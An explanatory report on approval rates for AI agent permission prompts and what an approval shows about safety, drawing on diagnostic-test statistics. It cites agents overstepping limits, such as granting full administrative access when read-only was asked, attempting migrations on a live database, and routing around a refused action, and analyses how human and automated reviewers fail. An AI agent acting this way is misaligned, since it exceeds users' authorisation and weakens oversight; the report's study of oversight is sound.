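# Near-universal approval of AI agent permission prompts and what an approval is worth

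## Permission prompts and the settings that replace them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, such as by running commands, editing files or operating a web browser. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agents stop and show a person a permission prompt, a request to approve or reject one action. People nearly always approve. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a high rate raises the question of how much an approval shows about whether the action was safe.

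Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. The agent reads the test and the code it checks, then asks to run the test suite with `npm test` and waits for the developer to approve. The output points to a date calculation that goes wrong at the end of the month, so the agent proposes a change to one file and waits again. The fix needs a library the project doesn't have yet, so the agent asks to download it and waits a third time.

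Each of these steps is a tool call. A language model only produces text, and the software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. When the model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a command or a file and its new contents, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The harness checks permissions after the model requests a call and before the call runs. Anthropic accordingly separates permission rules, which determine what runs, from instructions to the model, which influence what it attempts.

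### What a prompt shows and how a person can answer

Claude Code's short prompt for the test run has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), a brief description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question about whether to proceed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Some prompts show less, such as the default one in the agent Manus, which gives almost no context. Some products have richer displays, such as a diff, which marks the lines of a file that would change, but mostly for file edits and plans. Commands get the least detail, even though their effects are harder to guess.

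A command line names an action but doesn't describe what it will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code inside the script. Sometimes the missing information isn't on the computer at all. In a case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the closest match by name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it. A prompt showing only the delete command and a job number would have left the user to work out whose job it was.

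The developer can answer the prompt for the test run in four ways. A plain yes covers this command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow rule for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text, and the rule normally applies to every later session in the same project. For a file edit, this broader yes lasts only until the session ends. The third answer approves the command and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, and the fourth is no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a similar split between one-off approvals and broader grants in two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

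An agent may keep working after a developer refuses a request. If the developer adds a comment to the refusal, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason and the agent continues. A refusal without a comment usually ends the agent's turn. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had set.

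### Plans, and agents that click

Approving an action is different from approving a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan for changing it, and normally it cannot edit the source code until the user agrees. The user can accept the plan and leave the individual actions to an automated reviewer, accept it and check each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, which the user can compare with what they had in mind, but it does not contain the exact commands that will follow. For the failing test, a plan might propose correcting the month-end calculation using a date library, and a developer could sensibly agree to that without knowing which package the agent will download, or from where. With Devin, another coding agent, the user approves the plan and later reviews the finished changes.

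Coding agents act through text that a person can read, but a computer-use agent clicks and types in a browser or on a desktop, often working from screenshots. The same click may open a menu or submit a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Permission for these agents often covers a particular website or application. According to Anthropic, when a user of the browser agent Claude in Chrome chooses manual approval, the agent first draws up a plan that names the websites it may visit. In Codex, requests to use a desktop application still go to the user even when an automated reviewer handles other approvals, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could not approve or deny its actions.

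### Dangerous actions, overreach and false rejections

A dangerous action is one that could cause serious harm, usually hard to reverse. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its contents) on a database in live use.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked the agent to do. In one incident Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls such behaviour "overeager" when the request is harmless, and treats it as a problem of authorisation, separate from attacks on the agent and from lack of skill. Overreach can be harmless, such as tidying a file that nobody mentioned, and a dangerous action is not overreach if the user deliberately asked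 for it.

The opposite error is a false rejection, the refusal of a safe and wanted action. An automated reviewer might block an upload to a company's own storage because nobody has listed that storage as trusted. Anthropic says repeated blocks in Claude Code mostly come from missing context of this sort. People can also wrongly refuse a harmless command because they do not recognise it.

### From a prompt for every action to none

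The three steps of the failing-test session play out differently depending on how the user has configured the agent.

Claude Code's Manual mode comes closest to prompting for every action, and all three steps produce a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* exempts file reads and searches, along with a fixed list of commands that only display information. The user doesn't see most of what the agent reads, or anything an approved command does beyond what its text reveals.

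Allow rules reduce the number of prompts. Once the developer has saved the rule for `npm test *`, tests run without a prompt, while the edit and the download still require one. Claude Code compares the rule with the wording of the command, so it allows every command that fits the pattern, whatever the command does. A rule for `git log *` covers one command, used mainly to display a project's history, while a rule for all `python` commands covers any program the agent can write. Anthropic's documentation warns about `devbox run *`, a rule for a tool that starts other programs, because it matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Users can also add deny rules, which block matching commands, and ask rules, which force a prompt for them. Both take precedence over allow rules.

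In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and the agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode in Codex determines what a command can do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the usual settings for a project with version control, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access, so the test run and the edit proceed without interruption and only the download produces a prompt. A bad edit or the loss of a source file inside the folder also happens without a prompt, as does work the user didn't ask for. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than the participants had asked.

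OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this design as a way to reduce approval fatigue, since users no longer confirm each low-risk command. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code with a sandbox. Codex users can also turn prompts off altogether and keep the sandbox, which still limits what the agent can do.

With an automated reviewer, a separate AI model answers in the user's place. Codex sends its reviewer only the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, so in the example it would judge only the download. Claude Code's reviewer, part of a setting called auto mode, would normally check the test run too, although edits inside the project folder mostly skip review. A reviewer can't stop a dangerous action that it never receives or that it mistakes for a safe one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise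 between frequent prompts and none. In August it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and later versions of Claude Code made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Bypass mode removes the reviewer as well. It is called `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code and full access in Codex, which also accepts the short name `--yolo`. All three steps run immediately, as would almost anything else the agent tried. Claude Code keeps a few exceptions. Deny rules still apply, and by default it still intervenes when it recognises a command that would delete the user's home directory. In Codex, bypass mode also removes the sandbox. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent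 cannot damage the host computer.

### How 21 products trade effort against protection

In April 2026, 16 of the 21 products in the survey by Wang and colleagues let users limit the files, tools or networks an agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. These policies ranged from enforceable rules to plain-language instructions that the model might not follow. Mature products combined several of these controls.

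The survey then sorts the products by how much they demand of the user and how much protection they give. Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Bedrock offer strong protection but place a heavy burden on the user, because they start with tight restrictions and ask often. Aider and the early Replit Agent are at the other end. They start with few restrictions and demand little, and the survey links both to incidents. Most mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI, are in the middle. They ask for approval but let the user tell them to remember the answer. The weakness of this group is that each remembered approval lets the agent do more without asking, and users rarely tighten the permissions again.

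Wang and colleagues judged these placements from public documentation and did not measure how often each product interrupts people or how much harm it prevents. Codex also fits its group poorly because, as they note, it approves sandboxed operations automatically, which should reduce the burden on users.

No product in the survey combined little user effort with strong protection, and Wang and colleagues put only research prototypes in that category. One of them, RTBAS, asks the user only about actions it rates as risky. In its developers' experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. The survey also found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but Claude Code's auto mode now does this by default.

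Wang and colleagues nonetheless argue that approval by a person is indispensable. A request such as "fix this bug" omits a lot, including things only the user knows, such as how much risk they will tolerate. Even a more capable model would have to guess at these, whereas a person who approves an action states their intent directly. But this holds only if the person understands the action before approving it, and Wang and colleagues also describe users under constant prompting as "OK-button machines". Someone who clicks yes without reading supplies none of the knowledge the argument relies on.

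## What an approval can reveal about an action's safety

An approval is evidence of safety only if the person giving it rejects dangerous actions more often than safe ones. Someone who clicks yes without reading treats both alike, so their approval doesn't change the risk. Most people probably fall somewhere between that and careful review. Calculating how much their approvals lower the risk takes the same probability theory that epidemiologists use to interpret medical tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

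### Rejections and the risk that remains

The danger rate, p, is the share of prompted actions that are dangerous or outside what the user asked for. The catch rate, c, is the share of those dangerous actions that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of safe actions that the reviewer rejects.

Caught dangerous actions make up p times c of everything the reviewer sees. Safe actions are 1 − p of the total, so false rejections make up (1 − p) times f. Together they give the rejection rate, R:

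R = pc + (1 − p)f

The approval rate is 1 − R. Dangerous actions that get through make up p(1 − c) of the total, and dividing them by the share of actions approved gives the risk that an approved action is dangerous:

risk after approval = p(1 − c) / (1 − R)

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) gives equivalent formulas for diagnostic tests. There, p corresponds to the prevalence of the disease, c to the test's sensitivity and 1 − f to its specificity.

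Approval lowers the original risk p by a proportion of (c − R) / (1 − R). If the reviewer rejects dangerous actions at the same rate as actions in general, c equals R and the approval is worthless as evidence. If c is lower than R, an approved action is more dangerous than an average one. This could be the case with a reviewer who rejects harmless commands that look unfamiliar and approves dangerous ones that look familiar. The requirement that c exceed R also applies to medical tests. Rogan and Gladen argued in 1978 that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

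### Two illustrative reviewers

Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each see a million prompted actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. An inattentive reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as paid testers did in an Anthropic experiment with planted commands, and rejects 3% of all actions, as Claude Code users do. A selective reviewer catches 83% of the dangerous actions and rejects 0.4% of the safe ones, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did in early tests.

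| | Inattentive reviewer | Selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions rejected | 136 | 830 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 864 | 170 |
| Safe actions rejected | 29,864 | 3,996 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Dangerous actions per 1,000 approved | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The inattentive reviewer's approval lowers the risk from 1.00 to 0.89 per thousand, or by about 11%. The selective reviewer approves actions more often, but their approval lowers the risk by about 83%. A reviewer who approves more often can therefore give more informative approvals, because the selective reviewer avoids most of the inattentive reviewer's false rejections and catches six times as many dangerous actions.

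About 99.5% of the inattentive reviewer's rejections fall on safe actions, but so do 83% of the selective reviewer's, so a high percentage does not by itself prove carelessness. When dangerous actions are rare, rejecting even a small fraction of the safe ones produces more rejections than the dangerous ones can. Lewis and Torgerson show the same effect on an English cattle farm, where they estimate that just under 1% of the herd has bovine tuberculosis. A blood test detects 91% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, yet an animal that tests positive on this farm has only a 20% chance of being infected.

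### Measuring an answer in bits

Information theory offers a single measure of how much an answer conveys. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) developed the theory for messages sent over noisy channels, and doctors have since applied it to diagnostic tests. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) derives it from the idea of surprise. An event with probability q has a surprise of −log₂ q bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, and five heads in a row have five bits.

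If a reviewer approves 97% of the time, a yes carries 0.04 bits of surprise and a no about 5.06 bits, roughly as much as those five heads. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is the entropy of the answers:

0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. An even split between yes and no would have an entropy of one bit. An answer cannot provide more information about danger, or anything else, than its own entropy.

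If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the uncertainty about whether a given action is dangerous has an entropy of 0.0114 bits. An answer that is yes 97% of the time can convey at most 0.19 bits, about 17 times as much. How much the answers do convey about danger depends on how closely the rejections match the dangerous actions.

Mutual information is the amount by which the reviewer's answer reduces uncertainty about danger, averaged over both possible answers. After a yes from the inattentive reviewer, the remaining uncertainty is 0.0103 bits. A no raises the chance of danger to 4.5 per thousand, which increases the uncertainty to 0.0418 bits. Since 97% of answers are yes and 3% are no, the average is 0.01126 bits, compared with 0.01141 before the answer. The answer therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.00015 bits on average, or about 1%.

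For the selective reviewer, the same calculation gives 0.0058 bits, about half the uncertainty. The entropy of this reviewer's answers is 0.044 bits, less than a quarter of the inattentive reviewer's, but they convey 38 times as much information about danger.

Expressing the result as a share of the original uncertainty is an established way to score detectors. Gu, Fogla and colleagues proposed it in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* for software that watches computer networks for attacks. They also found that when attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves the score more than reducing missed attacks by the same factor. If one event in 100,000 is an attack and both error rates are 10%, the score is 0.14. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises it to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

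That sensitivity to false alarms can mislead anyone who cares mainly about harm. A reviewer who rejects 3% of all actions, including every dangerous one, would convey about 0.0051 bits. That is slightly less than the selective reviewer conveys, because most of the rejected actions are safe, so a rejection still leaves much doubt about whether the action is dangerous. But this reviewer approves no dangerous actions, while the selective reviewer approves 170 dangerous actions in every million. Bits don't measure what is at stake. As Benish points out, learning that a patient with an even chance of survival has died conveys as much information as learning the result of a coin toss.

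*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accounts for stakes by defining a signal's value as the expected loss it could prevent if used optimally, with mutual information as a special case. Compared with approving everything, the inattentive reviewer prevents 136 dangerous actions but wrongly rejects 29,864 safe ones. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does at least 220 times as much harm as a false rejection. For the selective reviewer, the threshold is about five times. Neither threshold accounts for the time people spend answering prompts. The harm from a command that could wipe a production database would easily exceed both thresholds, but the harm from one that might leave a stray file in a project folder probably would not exceed the inattentive reviewer's.

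### Why the approval rate does not identify the catch rate

Both examples started from a known catch rate. A company that records only clicks knows R, but it cannot use the formula to work backwards from R. Lewis and Torgerson describe the same problem in disease surveys, where there are three unknowns (here p, c and f) and the data provide only one number.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish a reviewer who catches every dangerous action from one who catches none. If two reviewers each reject 30,000 of a million actions, again with 1,000 dangerous ones among them, both approve exactly 97% of the time. The first might reject all 1,000 dangerous actions and 29,000 safe ones, while the second rejects 30,000 safe ones. Their false rejection rates would be nearly the same, at 2.90% and 3.00%. But an action approved by the first reviewer would have no risk of being dangerous, while one approved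 by the second would be slightly more likely to be dangerous than before the review.

The approval rate puts an upper limit on the share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches only when dangerous actions are more common than rejections. For example, if 10% of actions are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects 3% of all actions can catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

Knowing the catch rate is not enough to determine the danger rate. Rearranging the first formula gives p = (R − f) / (c − f), which is the estimator that Rogan and Gladen proposed for disease prevalence. With R at 3% and c at 13.6%, lowering the false rejection rate from 3.0% to 2.9% raises the estimated danger rate from zero to almost 1%. Few organisations could measure false rejections precisely enough to tell these apart. Edwards and colleagues had the same problem in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3%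 tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points.

Having several reviewers judge the same actions could in principle supply the missing numbers. Lewis and Torgerson show that three tests on one population produce seven independent counts, enough to estimate the prevalence of the condition and each test's two error rates. The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which Lewis and Torgerson consider doubtful when tests rely on similar biology. The assumption is also doubtful for permission prompts, because three people reading the same `python3 setup.py` lack the same information about what is in the script and are likely to miss the same dangers.

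### Planted actions and later grading

The most direct way to learn the catch rate is to plant dangerous actions among the real ones and count how many of the planted ones the reviewer rejects. The software must intercept planted actions so that approving them does no harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with proposals that are wrong in some important way for any agent whose safety case depends on human approval. It also calls for evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit proposals and how well they perform on a sample of their reviews.

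If the true catch rate is 13.6%, a test with only 100 planted dangerous actions will usually estimate it to within seven percentage points. The catch rate c and the rejection rate R are enough to calculate the proportion by which approval lowers the risk, (c − R) / (1 − R), without knowing the danger rate.

Airports have used the method for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require in baggage screening. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, gives the screener immediate feedback, and tracks each screener's monthly performance. Screeners who fall below the standard must take more training.

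The airport experience also suggests that planted tests can overstate how well reviewers detect danger. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, at 2% of trials for example, than when half the trials contained one. Planting dangerous commands often enough to measure attention quickly may therefore increase that attention. Planted items can also be easier to spot than real ones. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners described images that looked artificial and threats that were so easy to find that no terrorist would have put them there. Similarly, a planted command that deletes a home directory measures how people respond to an obvious danger, while a real dangerous command may look like routine work.

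The alternative is to grade real actions after the fact. This avoids relying on unrealistic tests and can measure the absolute level of risk, but it takes far more work. At 0.89 dangerous actions per 1,000 approved, a grader would have to examine about 112,000 randomly chosen approvals to find 100 dangerous ones. Grading only the actions that someone rejected or that looked suspicious would distort the results, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. For example, doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men with a high result on a blood test for prostate cancer, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that the usual corrections fail when a test has few false negatives. Anthropic has graded sessions from Claude Code, but only ones that its safety systems had already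 flagged, so the results can't show how often approved actions in general are dangerous.

Graders also need more than the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. For example, if an agent uploads a password file and then fixes a failing test, the code contains a correct fix and no trace of the upload.

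### Could a high approval rate be harmless?

It may be reasonable not to worry about a 97% approval rate. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so good review of a good agent also produces frequent approval. Even Anthropic, which argues that many users click reflexively, accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If agents rarely propose dangerous actions, failing to catch most of them matters little.

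How reassuring an approval is depends on how many of the proposed actions are dangerous, and the approval rate is poor evidence of that. If users reject 13.6% of dangerous actions, a 97% approval rate is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 22% of actions being dangerous.

Small risks also accumulate. Anthropic says that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when they answer prompts. At 100 prompts a day, a developer answers 1,000 in ten working days. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and dangerous actions occur independently, the chance that at least one runs in that time is 63% with no review, 58% with the inattentive reviewer and 16% with the selective one. If only one action in a million is dangerous, the chance is about 0.1% even with no review, and the argument holds. But in that case the user is safe because the agent rarely proposes dangerous actions,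 and the prompts prevent almost no harm.

Prompts may also prevent harm before anyone answers them. An agent that predicts a refusal might not propose a dangerous action, much as the chance of an audit can deter tax fraud even if auditors find little. Deterred actions would never appear in the record, so the catch rate would understate the protection that prompts provide.

Agents can adapt to how people respond to them. Cursor, a code editor company, trains its agent Composer on signals from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a version that learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written. This is some support for the idea that agents can learn restraint, but the training was on edits and did not involve permission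 prompts. The behaviour was also not selective enough to be useful. Composer would have made far fewer edits of any kind if Cursor had not changed the reward.

Restraint also depends on users refusing dangerous actions more often than safe ones. An agent facing the inattentive reviewer could expect approval for 86% of its dangerous actions, and nearly all the refusals it received would be for safe ones. A refusal also may not end the attempt, because the agent may then reach the same result in another way that the user would also have refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, so that refusing access to a password file could also forbid the agent from attempting anything that needs the password.

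A fair test of whether prompts restrain an agent would give the same agent the same tasks with and without prompts and count the dangerous actions it proposed. Without that comparison, restraint is only a possible benefit of prompts. Even if prompts did restrain the agent, an individual approval would be no more informative, because the reviewer would be just as likely to approve any dangerous action the agent still proposed.

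### When approvals become data

A careless approval can affect more than the action it approved, because software increasingly reuses approvals to make later decisions. The simplest case is an allow rule, which lets later matching commands run without anyone reviewing them. The human catch rate for those commands is zero, however carefully the person read the original prompt.

Some tools suggest rules for the user. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a built-in Claude Code command that searches up to 50 recent sessions for frequent actions and proposes up to 20 of them for the allow list. It considers only read-only actions and excludes any that could run arbitrary code. This is a sensible way to use the history because the command uses frequency only to find the annoying prompts, and applies a separate filter to decide which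 are safe to drop.

Other systems infer the judgement from the clicks. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer. Approvals and denials train a statistical model that scores each proposed action. After five approvals of changes to a minor file, for example, the agent is less likely to check in about similar changes in later sessions. In the evaluation, the system treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. A rate of 97% would pass that threshold whether the developer caught every dangerous action or none.

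Suppose a kind of change has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer approves it five times, judging it afresh each time. By the earlier formulas, five approvals from the selective reviewer would lower the risk to about one in seven million, while five from the inattentive reviewer would lower it only to about one in 1,800. Even that overstates the reduction, because someone who misunderstands a command the first time will probably misunderstand it the fifth. Hedwig has other protections, including fixed limits that learning cannot override, and it factors in test failures and how carefully the developer reviews changes. But Shukla and colleagues tested it with invented histories of cautious and permissive developers, so the evaluation does not show how it would respond to someone who had stopped reading.

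A model can predict users' permission choices accurately without identifying which actions are safe. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, and trained a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with users, who the study found often granted too much or too little access. In a setting like Claude Code, a model that approved everything would agree with users 97% of the time but block no unsafe actions.

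The same concern applies to training the agent itself. Cursor uses developers' acceptances and rejections to train Tab, its code-suggestion system, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Accepting a suggestion is decent evidence that it was helpful, since the developer can see the code and has to work with it afterward. Approving a command is weaker evidence that it was safe, because the permission prompt often leaves out what matters most about the action. If a company rewarded an agent for each approved command, the agent would be rewarded for 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands it sent to the inattentive reviewer.

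Automated reviewers can make a similar mistake without any training on clicks. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

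In the same study, 57.9% of the practitioners surveyed wanted audit logs or some other lasting record of what their agents did. Such a record would help them reconstruct an incident, but an entry marked "approved" shows only that someone clicked yes. That person may not have approved what happened, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if an organisation relies on human sign-off and the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the organisation's policy states, even when every log entry carries a person's name.

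## Approval rates recorded in deployed agents

Anthropic and Amazon appear to be the only companies that have published approval rates for agents in everyday use. Anthropic put the rate for Claude Code at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August. Neither account gives the period covered or the number of prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of interactive sessions in Kiro CLI, the terminal version of Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked for permission on 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

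| Published | Product | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Permission prompts, no period or sample size given | 93% approved |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Permission prompts, no period or sample size given | 97% approved |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Plans presented for approval, no period or sample size given | 39% rejected |
| November 2026 | Kiro CLI | Permission prompts in interactive sessions over one week | 97.1% approved |

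Kiro's figures are the most informative of these because they include how often the agent asked. Out of 10,000 tool calls, Kiro would ask about 1,580 times, and users would approve about 1,534 of the requests and reject 46. Users therefore rejected fewer than one in 200 tool calls. Users started 13.4% of that week's sessions in bypass mode, and Giri and Raina do not say whether they counted tool calls made in that mode. If they did, Kiro must have asked about more than 15.8% of tool calls in the remaining sessions.

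Two rival products have almost the same approval rate, which suggests that near-universal approval is not unique to Claude Code. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two agents request approval for different sets of actions.

### Why users reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, 13 times the rate for individual permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

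One reason they might is that plans are rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Of their nearly two million tool calls, only 2,966, or about one in 670, presented a finished plan, while more than 45% were shell commands. A plan is also easier to understand than a raw command, and it arrives before the agent has changed any code, when it is still easy to ask for something different.

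Many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. A developer who likes everything in a plan except the choice of date library will normally tell Claude Code to keep planning, which presumably counts as a rejection. People who use plan mode may also want more say than most users in how the agent does the work.

For these reasons, the 39% is weak evidence about how carefully people read commands. If users wanted changes to 39% of plans and objected to only 3% of commands, people who read everything carefully would produce the same two rates as people who read the plans but approve the commands without reading them. The plan figure does show that Claude Code users don't agree to everything the agent puts in front of them.

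### What the records leave out

An approval rate covers only the actions that led to a prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that the trigger varies by product. Codex prompts the user when a command needs to go beyond its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. That is less than half as often as Kiro prompts its users. OpenAI has not published the share of such requests that people approve. Its 99.1% approval rate is for an automated reviewer, measured on requests that users had already approved.

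Some destructive actions never lead to a prompt, so they are missing from any approval rate. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Either the application that runs the agent or the service that supplies the tool can require approval. The study paired 25 applications with destructive tools, and in 60.7% of the pairings neither side enforced approval by default. Every pairing had equal weight, so the figure is not the share of real deletions that go ahead without a prompt.

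Users also change the approval rate when they save rules that allow or deny certain requests without a prompt. Suppose a developer receives 100 prompts and refuses three, for an approval rate of 97%. Sixty of the approved requests were for test runs, so the developer saves an allow rule for tests. The same work then produces only 40 prompts, and the same three refusals lower the approval rate to 92.5%, although the developer is just as careful. A deny rule raises the rate by removing requests that the user would have refused.

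Bypass mode removes its users' answers from the approval rate, so its effect on the rate depends on who switches prompts off. The rate will fall if those users had been approving everything, and rise if they had often been refusing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

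The remaining heavy users can still account for most of the total, since someone who works with an agent all day answers far more prompts than someone who uses it once a week. Suppose one developer answers 1,000 prompts and approves 99% of them, while nine others answer 20 each and approve 80%. The overall approval rate is 96%, yet nine of the ten people refuse one request in five. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published how approval rates vary between users.

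Prompts may also come disproportionately from simple work. Anthropic found that, among customers who build their own agents on its models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Answers to permission prompts can be ambiguous. If a Claude Code user saves an allow rule, their last recorded decision about that kind of command is an approval. Wang and colleagues describe other systems, such as the agent-building toolkit LangChain, that let a person edit an action before approving it. If someone corrects a dangerous file path and then approves the action, a count of only approvals and denials could record the caught mistake as an ordinary approval.

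A refusal may only mean that the user changed their mind. Neither company has published users' reasons for refusing prompts, but Anthropic has classified why people interrupt Claude Code, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. The list of reasons does not include preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Claude assigned the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. If people refuse prompts for similar reasons, few of the refusals in the 3% concern safety.

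### The rise from 93% to 97%

At face value, the two Claude Code figures mean that the share of prompts users refuse fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. One possible explanation is habituation, the loss of attention to a message seen many times. But Anthropic has not shown that it calculated both figures the same way, and several other things changed in the meantime.

The group of people who still saw prompts changed. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one of its business plans, and by 10 July it was open to everyone. Users who switched no longer answered most prompts. Such a change can raise the overall approval rate even if nobody answers differently. For example, if careful users approve 91% of prompts and quick ones approve 99%, the overall rate is 93% when careful users answer three-quarters of all prompts and 97% when they answer a quarter.

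Anthropic also released new models during the period, and a model that proposes fewer unwanted commands gives its users less to refuse. The spread of allow rules probably lowered the approval rate, since people tend to write them for requests they always approve, and those requests then no longer produce prompts. Nobody outside the company can tell how large any of these effects were.

A sound comparison would follow the same users on similar work, with the same rules for when the agent asks permission and the same method of counting answers. Even then, a rise in the approval rate would not show whether people were approving dangerous actions more often or just refusing safe ones less often.

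### Coding sessions collected outside the companies

Researchers can use SWE-chat to partially check the companies' records. Baumann and colleagues gathered its sessions between January and September 2026 from 589 users and more than 700 public code repositories. All the users had installed a tool from the company Entire that stores a record of each session next to the code it produced. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

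In those Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. In another 46% of turns, they objected after the agent finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The rates were similar whether the agent had written almost all of the code or none of it.

People who object to half of what an agent does are paying attention to its work, but most of their objections come after the turn is over, too late to stop a deletion or an upload. An interruption can come in time. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

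Baumann and colleagues do not report an approval rate for permission prompts. To calculate one from session logs, a researcher would have to separate the commands users approved from those an allow rule let through. Some of the interruptions may be refused prompts, because refusing without a comment usually ends Claude Code's turn.

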